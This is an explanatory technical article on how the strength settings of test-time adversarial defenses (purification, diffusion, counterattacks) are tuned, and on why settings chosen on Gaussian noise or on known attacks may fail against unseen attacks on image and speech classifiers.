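# Setting the strength of a test-time defense on Gaussian noise instead of known attacks

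## Adversarial examples, test-time defenses and the settings they need

A test-time defense runs while a trained model is in use and tries to undo deliberate tampering with the model's input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker alters a photograph slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the defense cleans the photograph, or corrects what the classifier computes from it, before the classifier outputs a label. Nearly all such defenses have a *strength setting*, a number that controls how strongly the defense acts, such as the number of cleaning steps. Designers can choose this number by testing several values against known attacks. Some instead test the values on images with random Gaussian noise, hoping that a value that works well on noise will also work against attacks they have never seen.

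### Small changes, measured exactly

An image x can be represented as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the change δ is small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines "small" as a distance of at most ε, the perturbation budget, between the original and altered images. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows, and so should not alter the label.

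Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule for calculating the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows a few large changes or many tiny ones.

A perturbation budget ε means little unless its norm is also given. Common budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, which are far from equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each value by 8/255 has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

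### How attackers find the perturbation

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a near-universal attack for anyone who can compute the model's gradients. PGD changes the input to increase the classifier's loss L, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y.

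1. Start at a random point among the images that lie within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by exactly α.
3. If the step has left the allowed region, project back to the nearest allowed image. For L∞ this means clipping each value's change to at most ε. Then return to step 2, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

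For the L∞ case, one round is xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

Researchers report two percentages. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that the system labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the same share for attacked images. Any defense in the system runs during both measurements. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack at a particular budget. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack that misses the worst perturbation gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

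That bound can be very loose, because PGD sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute these failures to its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

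Using varied attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the AutoAttack tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% against the version with the other loss. For all but one of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

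### What the attacker knows about the defense

When a defense sits in front of the classifier, it matters which system the attacker used to compute the perturbation. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes it on the undefended model and then tries the resulting image on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn that a defended model can pass this test merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original model. The attacker may also use a substitute that resembles the target more closely. For instance, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compute perturbations through one purifier and try them on others, with no access to the target's parameters, gradients or outputs.

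An *adaptive attack* takes the defense into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require the attacker to construct it after the designer has completely specified the defense, limited only by the agreed budget and access rules. Carlini and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defense works except the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, so the attacker also knows the strength setting.

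An adaptive attack is not always a hard test of a defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, even though their designers had already tested almost all of them with some adaptive attack.

### Training a robust model, or cleaning up at test time

The main alternative to a test-time defense is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation of each training image that causes the largest loss, and the outer problem is to find the model weights that minimise the average of those losses. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the perturbed images. The weights stay fixed after training, and classifying an image takes no more computation than with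 an ordinarily trained model.

A test-time defense can leave the classifier unchanged and do extra computation on each new input. Wang and colleagues write the most common arrangement as f(g(x)), where g is a purifier meant to remove the perturbation and f is the classifier. Croce and colleagues also include methods that adjust the model's parameters or internal activations during use. Across the nine defenses they examined, classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying model alone.

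Designers can combine adversarial training with a test-time defense. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. Adding the defense raised the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 48.22% to 56.08%. Accuracy was 53.58% when the attacker could compute gradients through every part of the defense, which removed about a third of the gain.

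### Three kinds of defense and their strength settings

*Iterative purification* changes the input in small steps to improve a score that should be better for clean images. The score may come from a generative model, an auxiliary network or the classifier itself. The anti-adversary method, for example, adds a perturbation that raises the classifier's confidence in its current prediction. The number and size of the steps set the defense's strength. Among the defenses that Croce and colleagues studied, the number of gradient steps ranged from 1 to 40.

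Taking more steps can make a test-time defense less accurate. In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) trained a purifier to restore the clean image and then move it K steps in the direction that lowers the classifier's loss. Against PGD perturbations computed without accounting for the purifier, robust accuracy rose from 73.13% with K = 0 to 86.10% with K = 1, but fell to 56.21% with K = 7.

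*Diffusion purification* uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced the method as DiffPure. The defense mixes the incoming image with Gaussian noise to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, then runs the diffusion model's denoising process on the mixture and passes the result to the classifier. The strength setting is the timestep t*, a number between 0 and 1 that determines α. At t* = 0 the image is unchanged, and as t* grows, α falls and noise makes up more of the mixture. The value must be large enough to remove the perturbation without also removing the content that identifies the class.

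Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.15 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe the method as two short algorithms, one that adds noise up to t* and one that denoises along a schedule of timesteps, which the designer also chooses. The noise added by the first algorithm is part of the defense and is separate from any noise that a designer adds to test images to choose t*.

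*Feature correction and counterattack* were developed around CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, CLIP converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for a phrase describing each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog". It then picks the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image embedding. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), an attack with an L∞ budget of only 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 61.51% to 2.70%.

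Some defenses correct the image embedding and leave the image unchanged. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such methods, including CLIPure, which purifies the embedding, and COLA, which maps it into the region spanned by the class phrases. Lao and colleagues correct features in other networks by shifting the image a few pixels in each direction, realigning the resulting features and averaging them. The largest allowed shift sets the strength of their defense. With a limit of three pixels, it averages the features from 49 versions of the image.

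Xing and colleagues modify the image instead. Their counterattack runs PGD for N steps to push the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started, on the theory that the attacker has left the embedding stuck in a bad region. The main strength setting is N, and they fixed the counterattack's budget at 4/255. The defense first adds a little random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves. The embeddings of adversarial images tend to move unusually little, so it counterattacks only when the movement is below a threshold. With N = 2, average accuracy against the 1/255 attack rose from 2.70% to 39.17%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The attacker in that experiment knew CLIP's weights but nothing about the counterattack, so this was a transfer attack and a fairly lenient test.

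### Choosing a value in advance

Xing and colleagues could set their threshold from clean images alone, because it depends only on how those images respond to random noise. They had no comparable way to set N, the number of steps. They used two steps against the 1/255 attack and five against a 4/255 attack. They acknowledge that N is hard to tune without knowing the attack's strength, and recommend at most three steps in that case.

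Clean images are a poor guide to this kind of setting. In DiffPure, clean accuracy falls steadily as t* increases, so a designer who looked only at clean accuracy would turn the defense off. The designer also needs altered images, and Gaussian noise is about the easiest alteration to make because it requires no model, label or gradient. To make a noisy image at noise level σ, the designer adds an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each of the image's d values.

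Each random number has an expected square of σ², so the noise vector n has E‖n‖² = dσ² and a typical L2 length of σ√d. When d is large, this length hardly varies from draw to draw. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, give or take roughly 0.02. This equals the L2 length of the longest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, although about a third of the noisy values move by more than 8/255 and so exceed the L∞ limit. Matching an L2 budget of 0.5 would require a σ of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. The length also grows with image size. At 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size for CLIP, σ = 8/255 produces noise of length 12.2.

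A designer can therefore add Gaussian noise of any chosen length to images and count how many the defended classifier labels correctly at each candidate setting. An attacker, however, picks a direction in a space of 3,072 or more dimensions because it causes errors. The designer has to choose the number of steps or the timestep before seeing that attack.

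## Why no single strength suits every attack

A designer who fixes the strength in advance can set it too low or too high. Too low a strength causes *under-correction*, where enough of the perturbation survives to keep the classifier wrong, and too high a strength causes *over-correction*, where the defense erases what the classifier needs to recognise the class.

The same setting can be too weak for one image and too strong for another. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 images at the timestep Nie and colleagues had chosen, t* = 0.1, or 100 steps on a 1,000-step scale. On one attacked image, 100 steps left enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. The classifier labelled a picture of a dog as a frog after 100 steps but as a dog after 60, though the two cleaned images can look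 identical to a person. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, calls mistakes like the frog label "purification errors".

### Why accuracy should rise and then fall

In a simple model, the classifier gets an attacked image right only if the defense removes the perturbation and leaves the class recognisable. At strength s, the first happens with probability R(s) and the second with probability C(s). If these are independent, robust accuracy is R(s) × C(s). As s grows, R rises and C falls. Extra strength helps as long as R grows by a larger percentage than C shrinks, and accuracy peaks where the two percentages are equal.

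For a worked case, take R(s) = 1 − e^(−s/b) and C(s) = e^(−s/c). Here b is larger for attacks that take more strength to undo, and c is larger for images that tolerate more cleaning. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives a best strength of

s* = b · ln(1 + c/b).

With c = 20, the best strength is about 3.0 against an attack with b = 1 and about 7.2 against an attack with b = 4. Using 3.0 against the harder attack gives 46% accuracy instead of the possible 58%. Using 7.2 against the easier one gives 70% instead of 82%. These curves are invented, and a real defense may not follow them, but they show how the best strength for one attack can give accuracy 12 points below the best possible on another. An unattacked image has no perturbation to remove, so its accuracy in this model is C(s), which only falls as s increases.

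### Measured curves

An experiment on speech comes close to measuring the two errors separately. A speaker-verification system scores how similar two recordings sound and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. Its *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate with AudioPure, a defense that applies DiffPure's method to sound. The experiment attacked 4,000 pairs of recordings with 50 rounds of MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that adds momentum to the steps, and computed the perturbations on the undefended system.

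| AudioPure timestep | Error on unaltered recordings | Error on attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% |

This curve is upside down because it plots error, where lower is better. One timestep of purification removes nearly all of the attack's effect. With more timesteps, error rises on both attacked and unaltered recordings because the purifier damages the speech itself. At timestep 3, error is only 0.60 points higher on attacked recordings than on unaltered ones, so over-correction accounts for most of the remaining error.

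Bai and colleagues also tested AudioPure's steps separately. When they added its noise but skipped the denoising, the error on attacked recordings was 4.05%, 4.90% and 5.95% at the three timesteps. When they scaled the recording down as AudioPure does but added no noise, the error stayed at 69.35%. In this test, the injected noise provides nearly all the protection, and at timestep 3 the denoising increases the error.

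NAPPure, an iterative purifier for images, shows a similar peak over a longer range. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, designed it for attacks that do more than add small numbers to the pixels, such as blurring the image, bending it or covering part of it with a patch. The designer tells the defense which kind of alteration to expect, and the defense estimates the details. It starts with the received image x′ as its guess at the clean image x, and with "no alteration" as its guess at the alteration's parameters θ. Each iteration then adjusts both guesses to reduce

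‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(θ) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − T(x, θ)‖².

D is a diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small when x looks like a natural image, and the second penalises large alterations. In the third term, T applies the guessed alteration to the guessed clean image, so the term is small when the result matches the defense's input.

Nan and colleagues varied the number of iterations on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, with a 7 × 7 pixel adversarial patch in the middle of each 32 × 32 image. Robust accuracy was 63.48% after 100 iterations, 72.26% after 200, 74.22% after 500 and 60.74% after 1,000. The gap between 200 and 500 iterations is about ten of the 512 test images and could easily be chance. The drop from 500 to 1,000 is about 69 images, which is much less likely to be chance. They suggest that the long run over-optimises the patch parameters. They don't report clean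 accuracy for the four iteration counts, so it is unclear whether 1,000 iterations would also have reduced accuracy on unattacked signs.

Setting λ₁ too low or too high reduced robust accuracy against bending attacks on the same signs. With λ₂ fixed at 5, accuracy was 44% at λ₁ = 0, 57% at 0.01, 46% at 0.1 and 6% at 1. A high λ₁ makes the defense less likely to infer a large alteration, so some of the bending stays in the image. With a low λ₁, the defense overcorrects and bends the image in new ways.

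This pattern predates diffusion purification. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) defended ImageNet images by overwriting randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smoothing the result. They tested 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 overwritten pixels against six attacks. Average robust accuracy across the six was 84.0%, 87.6%, 80.8% and 71.3%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 80.3% over the same range.

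A year later, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, tested four ordinary image-smoothing filters on a much larger scale. They took the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-152 classifier labelled correctly, attacked them with 20 rounds of PGD, and smoothed the attacked images. Strength was the number of smoothing iterations for two filters and the size of the neighbourhood being averaged for the other two. As strength increased, accuracy rose and then fell for all four.

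Some experiments show only part of the curve. In one test of the purifier in *PurSAMERE* (2026), robust accuracy was still rising at the highest strength. The attack approximated the purifier's gradients and ran for 20 steps. Increasing the strength setting from 2 to 2.5 raised robust accuracy by 15.18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.73 points. Increasing it again to 3 raised robust accuracy by only 5.73 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.77 points.

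A defense for graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, may avoid the fall in accuracy. In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the number of diffusion steps from 1 to 9 on one dataset and from 1 to 12 on another, with three attacks on each. Accuracy generally rose, then showed no significant decline. They credit a mechanism that adds more noise to edges that look tampered with and less to the rest, which should limit over-correction. That is plausible, and removing the mechanism did lower accuracy in a separate test. But they did not report varying the number of steps without it, and accuracy could also decline beyond 12 steps.

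### The budget and effort behind an attack

The peak moves to a different strength when the attack budget changes, and the budget is only one cause of such shifts. The designer therefore cannot just find the peak once, using whichever attack is at hand, and keep that setting.

Showing that the best strength depends on the attack budget requires sweeping the strength separately at each budget. A drop in accuracy at larger budgets is not enough. Nan and colleagues kept NAPPure's settings fixed while they enlarged the patch from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 pixels, and robust accuracy fell from 85.16% to 74.22% to 67.97%. A different setting might have done better against the largest patch, or every setting might have lost as much accuracy. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, ran separate sweeps for a defense of CLIP and found that the best noise scale grows with the budget. Xing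 and colleagues likewise used more counterattack steps against the larger of their two budgets.

An attacker can also strengthen an attack within the same budget by running more rounds. Bai and colleagues tested this with a defense that only adds Gaussian noise to the recording. The noise level σ sets the defense's strength.

| Attack | σ = 0.005 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 rounds (equal error rate) | **2.70%** | 3.15% | 5.10% |
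| MI-FGSM, 50 rounds (equal error rate) | 4.75% | **3.80%** | 5.30% |
| MI-FGSM, 200 rounds (equal error rate) | 4.40% | **3.95%** | 5.00% |
| FAKEBOB (attack success rate) | 4.07% | 3.13% | **2.53%** |

The lightest noise (0.005) works best against 10 rounds of MI-FGSM, and the middle level (0.01) works best against 50 or 200. The differences are small. With 2,000 same-speaker pairs and 2,000 different-speaker pairs, 0.45 points is about nine more errors of each kind. But the same switch appears with both the L2 and L∞ versions of PGD, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

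An attack with more rounds does not always need a stronger defense. When Tang and colleagues fixed the smoothing and increased PGD from 1 round to 100, accuracy first dropped and then recovered. Similarly, in the speech results, going from 50 to 200 rounds of MI-FGSM raised the undefended system's error from 69.35% to 81.20%, but with noise at σ = 0.005 the error fell slightly, from 4.75% to 4.40%. In both studies the attacker worked against the undefended model. The extra rounds may have made the perturbation more specific to that model and so easier for a defense to disrupt.

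### The kind of perturbation

The best strength plausibly depends on the type of change the attacker makes to the input as well as its size, though the evidence that the type matters is weaker.

FAKEBOB, in the last row of the table, is an imperfect example. It attacks by querying the system and observing the scores, without access to gradients, and the heaviest noise worked best against it. But its budget was 160, compared with 30 for MI-FGSM, and that alone might explain the difference. The measure also differs, because FAKEBOB's success rate counts only the impostors that the system accepts at a fixed threshold. Noise heavy enough to lower every similarity score would reduce that rate even while it locked out genuine speakers, whereas the equal error rate would reflect the harm to them.

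NAPPure offers more direct evidence, because its appendix lists different settings for each kind of attack. For CIFAR-10, the appendix gives 20 iterations against ordinary additive perturbations and 500 against blurring, bending and patches. For ImageNet, it gives 10 and 100. The main text, however, gives 500 iterations for all experiments. Nan and colleagues also compared iteration counts only on patch attacks, so they haven't shown that the counts they chose for other attacks work better than alternatives.

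Each experiment used the values of λ₁ and λ₂ that worked best in a search on attacked validation images. On GTSRB, λ₁ was 0.1 for additive perturbations, 0.01 for bending and patches, and 0.001 for blurring. The best setting clearly depends on the kind of attack. A hundredfold difference in λ₁ does not mean a hundredfold difference in strength, though, because λ₁ multiplies a different quantity depending on the attack: pixel changes for additive perturbations, the weights of a blur filter for blurring, and the width of the patch for patches.

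Prakash and colleagues warn that the best settings for one attack may not be the best for another, since attacks that minimise different norms leave different kinds of noise. In their own tests, though, overwriting 100 pixels was the best of four values against all six attacks. Those values were a factor of ten apart, so the true best strengths could still differ between attacks without the difference showing up in the results.

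### The individual input

Images differ in how much correction they need, even under the same attack. The dog that became a frog is one of a few examples Sun and colleagues picked to illustrate this, but these are too few to show how common the problem is. Tang and colleagues examined all 39,156 of their images.

Accuracy varied widely between classes. With one attack and one smoothing filter, it ranged from below 20% in the worst ImageNet category to almost 100% in the best. The choice of test images can also change which filter appears better. One subset contained more than 10,000 attacked images that anisotropic diffusion had restored to the correct class, selected because the classifier was most confident on them. Anisotropic diffusion scores 100% on this subset by construction, and the bilateral filter scores 88.51%. A subset built the same way around the bilateral filter reverses the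 order, with 100% for the bilateral filter and 92.79% for anisotropic diffusion. Even a test on 10,000 images can therefore rank filters unfairly if the selection is biased.

Finally, they asked how much a defense could gain by choosing the strength for each image. They ran anisotropic diffusion on every attacked image for up to 30 iterations and recorded the smallest number that restored the correct label. If none did, they counted the image as lost.

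| PGD budget (L∞, pixel values from 0 to 1) | Same iteration count for all images | Count chosen for each image in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 70.1% |

The gains of 11.4 and 14.6 points correspond to roughly 4,500 and 5,700 images that are classified correctly at some number of iterations but not at the shared number. The shared number was already a generous baseline, because the filters were tuned on the attacked images themselves.

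No deployed defense can use this procedure, because the rule amounts to stopping when the label is correct, and the correct label is not available in deployment. A defense can produce 30 smoothed versions of an image, but if the classifier labels some of them "dog" and others "frog", the procedure gives no way to choose between the two labels.

The count is also lenient, because an image passes if its label is right after any of the 30 iterations, even if it is wrong again after the next one. A classifier that picked at random among five plausible labels would be right at least once in 30 independent tries 99.9% of the time. Successive smoothing steps produce similar images, so the tries are far from independent and the inflation must be much smaller. But some of the rescued images may have been labeled correctly only by chance.

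The hindsight figures still give an upper bound, because no rule for choosing among the 30 iteration counts can produce the right label if none of the counts does. A rule for this filter therefore cannot exceed 83.6% on the weaker attack or 70.1% on the stronger one, and in practice it would have to choose from the image alone. It would also have to recognise unattacked images and leave them mostly unchanged, which the experiment did not test. Tang and colleagues left designing such a rule to future work.

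## What counts as an unseen attack, and how known attacks shape the settings

Without a rule that picks the strength for each image, a designer has to fix one value for all of them. Write θ for the strength setting and Θ for the list of candidates, such as 1 to 10 purification steps. The proxy q is a labelled set of altered images that stands in for the real attack, and Acc(θ; q) is the share of those images that the defended classifier labels correctly at setting θ. The designer chooses

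θ_q = the θ in Θ with the highest Acc(θ; q), subject to Acc(θ; clean) ≥ c,

where c is the lowest clean accuracy the designer will accept.

The defense then faces an attack A, which may look nothing like q. *Selection regret* is the accuracy lost by having chosen on q:

Regret = max over θ of Acc(θ; A) − Acc(θ_q; A).

Regret is never negative if the maximum covers only settings that meet the same floor c. It is zero when θ_q is also the best setting against A. The speaker-verification results of Bai and colleagues give a small example, using error instead of accuracy. A designer who picked the noise level on 10 rounds of MI-FGSM would choose σ = 0.005. Against 50 rounds, the error is 4.75% with that setting and 3.80% with σ = 0.01, so the regret is 0.95 points.

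Regret measures how good the choice of setting was, not how good the defense is. If every candidate setting fails against A, regret is close to zero even though the defense is useless. But high accuracy does limit regret. No setting can exceed 100%, so a defense that labels 97% of attacked images correctly has lost at most 3 points to a poor choice.

Regret also takes more computation to measure when the attacker reacts to the defense. A transfer attack produces one fixed set of images, and the designer can test every θ on it. An adaptive attacker computes new images for each θ, so Acc(θ; A) becomes Acc(θ; A(θ)) and the designer must run a separate attack for each θ.

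### Six ways an attack can be new

Researchers call an attack "unseen" when it differs in any of several ways from the attack used to tune the defense. The tuning attack might be, for example, L∞ PGD at 8/255, with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The images | The same attack on images that played no part in the tuning |
| The budget | PGD at 16/255 |
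| The algorithm | Square Attack at 8/255 |
| The norm | PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 |
| The type of perturbation | A patch, a blur or a bend |
| The attacker's response | PGD with gradients computed through the defense at its chosen setting |

An attack can be new in several of these ways, and the rows are not ordered by difficulty. PGD at 2/255 would also have a new budget, but it would be easier to defend against.

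A common test is to tune a defense on PGD at 8/255 and then report its accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. The norm, budget and type of perturbation stay the same. The algorithm is only partly new, because two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD. The attacker's response to the defense is new if AutoAttack runs on the whole defended system. By a strict definition, an attack is unseen only if neither its examples nor its budget influenced the settings, so AutoAttack at 8/255 does not qualify.

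An unseen attack can be weaker than the known one. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a defense that applies random transformations to several copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 89.04%. With a budget of 16/255, AutoAttack reduced this to 85.46%, a standard attack that averages gradients over random draws reduced it to 70.79%, and an attack they designed reduced it to 6.34%. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defense is random. A designer who had tuned on the standard attack and reported AutoAttack as the unseen one would have seen accuracy almost 15 points higher on the unseen attack.

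### Settings that depend on the budget

A defense built without adversarial examples can still have a setting that depends on the attacker's budget. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) built a purifier from a generative model that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. The purifier replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within ε_defend brightness levels of the original. They trained the model on clean images and describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the attack. But they chose ε_defend to overestimate the attack budget while keeping clean accuracy high, and deliberately overestimating a budget requires some idea of its size.

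On CIFAR-10 they set ε_defend to 16 and tested attack budgets of 2, 8 and 16 levels. Against the strongest of their attacks, an ordinarily trained classifier was 71%, 46% and 24% accurate with the defense, and 7%, 0% and 0% accurate without it. They kept one value throughout to show that the method is insensitive to the budget. The purifier helped at all three budgets, but the results don't show whether 16 was a good choice for a budget of 2. Measuring that regret would require a comparison with other values of ε_defend.

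Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, use a formula to set their defense's noise level from the attack budget ε. Their method, IG-Defense, runs the classifier twice. The first run adds Gaussian noise to the image and guesses the class. The second keeps only the neurons that matter most to that class, for instance 50 out of 512, and mutes the others. As in DiffPure, the noise is part of the defense. Its level is σ = ε/2, which gives 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. They justify this choice by plotting clean and robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 classifier, with σ between 1/255 and 16/255. More noise raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and at 4/255 the loss in clean accuracy was still small.

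They later varied the budget of AutoAttack on the same classifier. One version of the defense raised robust accuracy by 0.53 points at 4/255, 2.31 at 8/255, 2.07 at 16/255 and 0.19 at 32/255. They note that clean accuracy did not change with the budget, which implies that σ stayed at 4/255 and that three of the four budgets were new. At 32/255 the classifier alone is right only 0.52% of the time, so there is little accuracy to recover. At 4/255 it is right 71.10% of the time, yet the defense adds less than a quarter of what it adds at the original budget of 8/255. The formula would have set σ to 2/255 there, which might have worked better or worse.

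Their main evaluation is stricter in a different respect, because it counts an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeds. Six of the nine are transfer attacks that exploit the defense's reliance on its first guess. For the same classifier and version of the defense, the gain falls from 2.31 points under AutoAttack to 0.91 points in this evaluation. All nine attacks use a budget of 8/255, so the evaluation is a good test of new algorithms and of an attacker who responds to the defense, but it doesn't test a new budget.

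Xing and colleagues relied on the budget more heavily, because their test-time counterattacks (TTC) took more steps against the larger budget. Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, call the higher count often unrealistic, since the user does not know the attack's strength beforehand. In their results, the extra steps lowered TTC's accuracy on clean images. Its average over 15 datasets was 63.02% in the tests at 1/255 and 60.11% with the five steps used at 4/255. On OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs, it fell from 83.35% to 64.70%. A user who prepared for the stronger attack would get the lower accuracy even if no attack came.

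Brahma and Biswas used the same settings for their defense at both budgets. Against 10 steps of PGD at 4/255, it averaged 48.73%, compared with 21.45% for TTC. Their defense treats an image as adversarial when a measure of how the embedding responds to two levels of noise passes a threshold. They plot clean and robust accuracy for different thresholds under PGD at 1/255. A designer who chose the threshold from those curves would be using a known attack, though 4/255 would still be a new budget. Malik and colleagues specify that ReACT-CLIP receives no information about whether an image is adversarial or what the attack budget is. That condition applies while the defense is running and doesn't limit what a designer used earlier to choose the settings.

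### Settings chosen by their results against attacks

The most direct way to use knowledge of attacks is to run them and keep the settings that work. Song and colleagues came close to this with a second version of PixelDefend, which is meant to skip purification for images to which the generative model already assigns high probability. They set the cut-off using knowledge of the possible attacks, and acknowledge that this version is "no longer attack-agnostic". With an adversarially trained classifier, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86–88% to 90%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it raised accuracy against the strongest attack from 76% to 84% at a budget of 25 levels. Those gains reflect both treating images differently and knowing the attacks.

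Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their defense explicitly to maximise robust accuracy at a preset L∞ budget. They doubted that random-transformation defenses worked, and wanted to build the best one they could before attacking it. Their defense draws on a pool of 33 transformations, such as rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, each with its own strength or probability of use. They set these values by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. In every trial, they trained a network and then attacked it. To save time, they used a tenth or a fifth of the training images, 200 evaluation images and 100 attack steps. A search of up to 160 trials still took about two days on two graphics cards.

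These shortcuts made the score less reliable. An accuracy measured on 200 images has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the best of 160 trials probably led partly by luck. The attack was also too short. One version of their new attack left the finished Imagenette defense with 80.10% accuracy after 50 steps, 63.75% after 200 and 51.68% after 800. Their full attack, which adds a better optimiser, reduced accuracy to the 6.34% reported above. The norm and budget were the same as in the search, so the drop came from a longer and better attack.

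The selection regret in that collapse depends on how well other combinations of transformations would have done. If one of them would have kept 40% accuracy against the full attack, the regret is about 34 points. If every combination falls to a few per cent, the regret is small and no proxy could have found a setting that worked. When they tested seven groups of transformations one at a time against a 200-step attack, none kept more than 8.35% accuracy, which suggests that the defense had no good setting.

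Comparisons between defenses raise a related problem, because the designer of a new defense must also choose settings for the older ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends against attackers who query a model and read its class scores. It multiplies the raw scores by a new random positive number for each query. The top class stays the same, but the attacker gets misleading feedback about whether a change to the image helped.

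One rival defense adds noise of level σ to the network's internal features. Its designers reported how much their configurations reduced clean accuracy but didn't give σ, so Dashtbani and colleagues searched for a value for each of four classifiers and kept the one that was more robust against most of the attacks. The chosen values ranged from 0.35 to 3.0. This tuning favoured the rival because they chose its σ using the same attacks as in the comparison. Random logit scaling still had a lower attack success rate in all 20 main pairings of attack and classifier.

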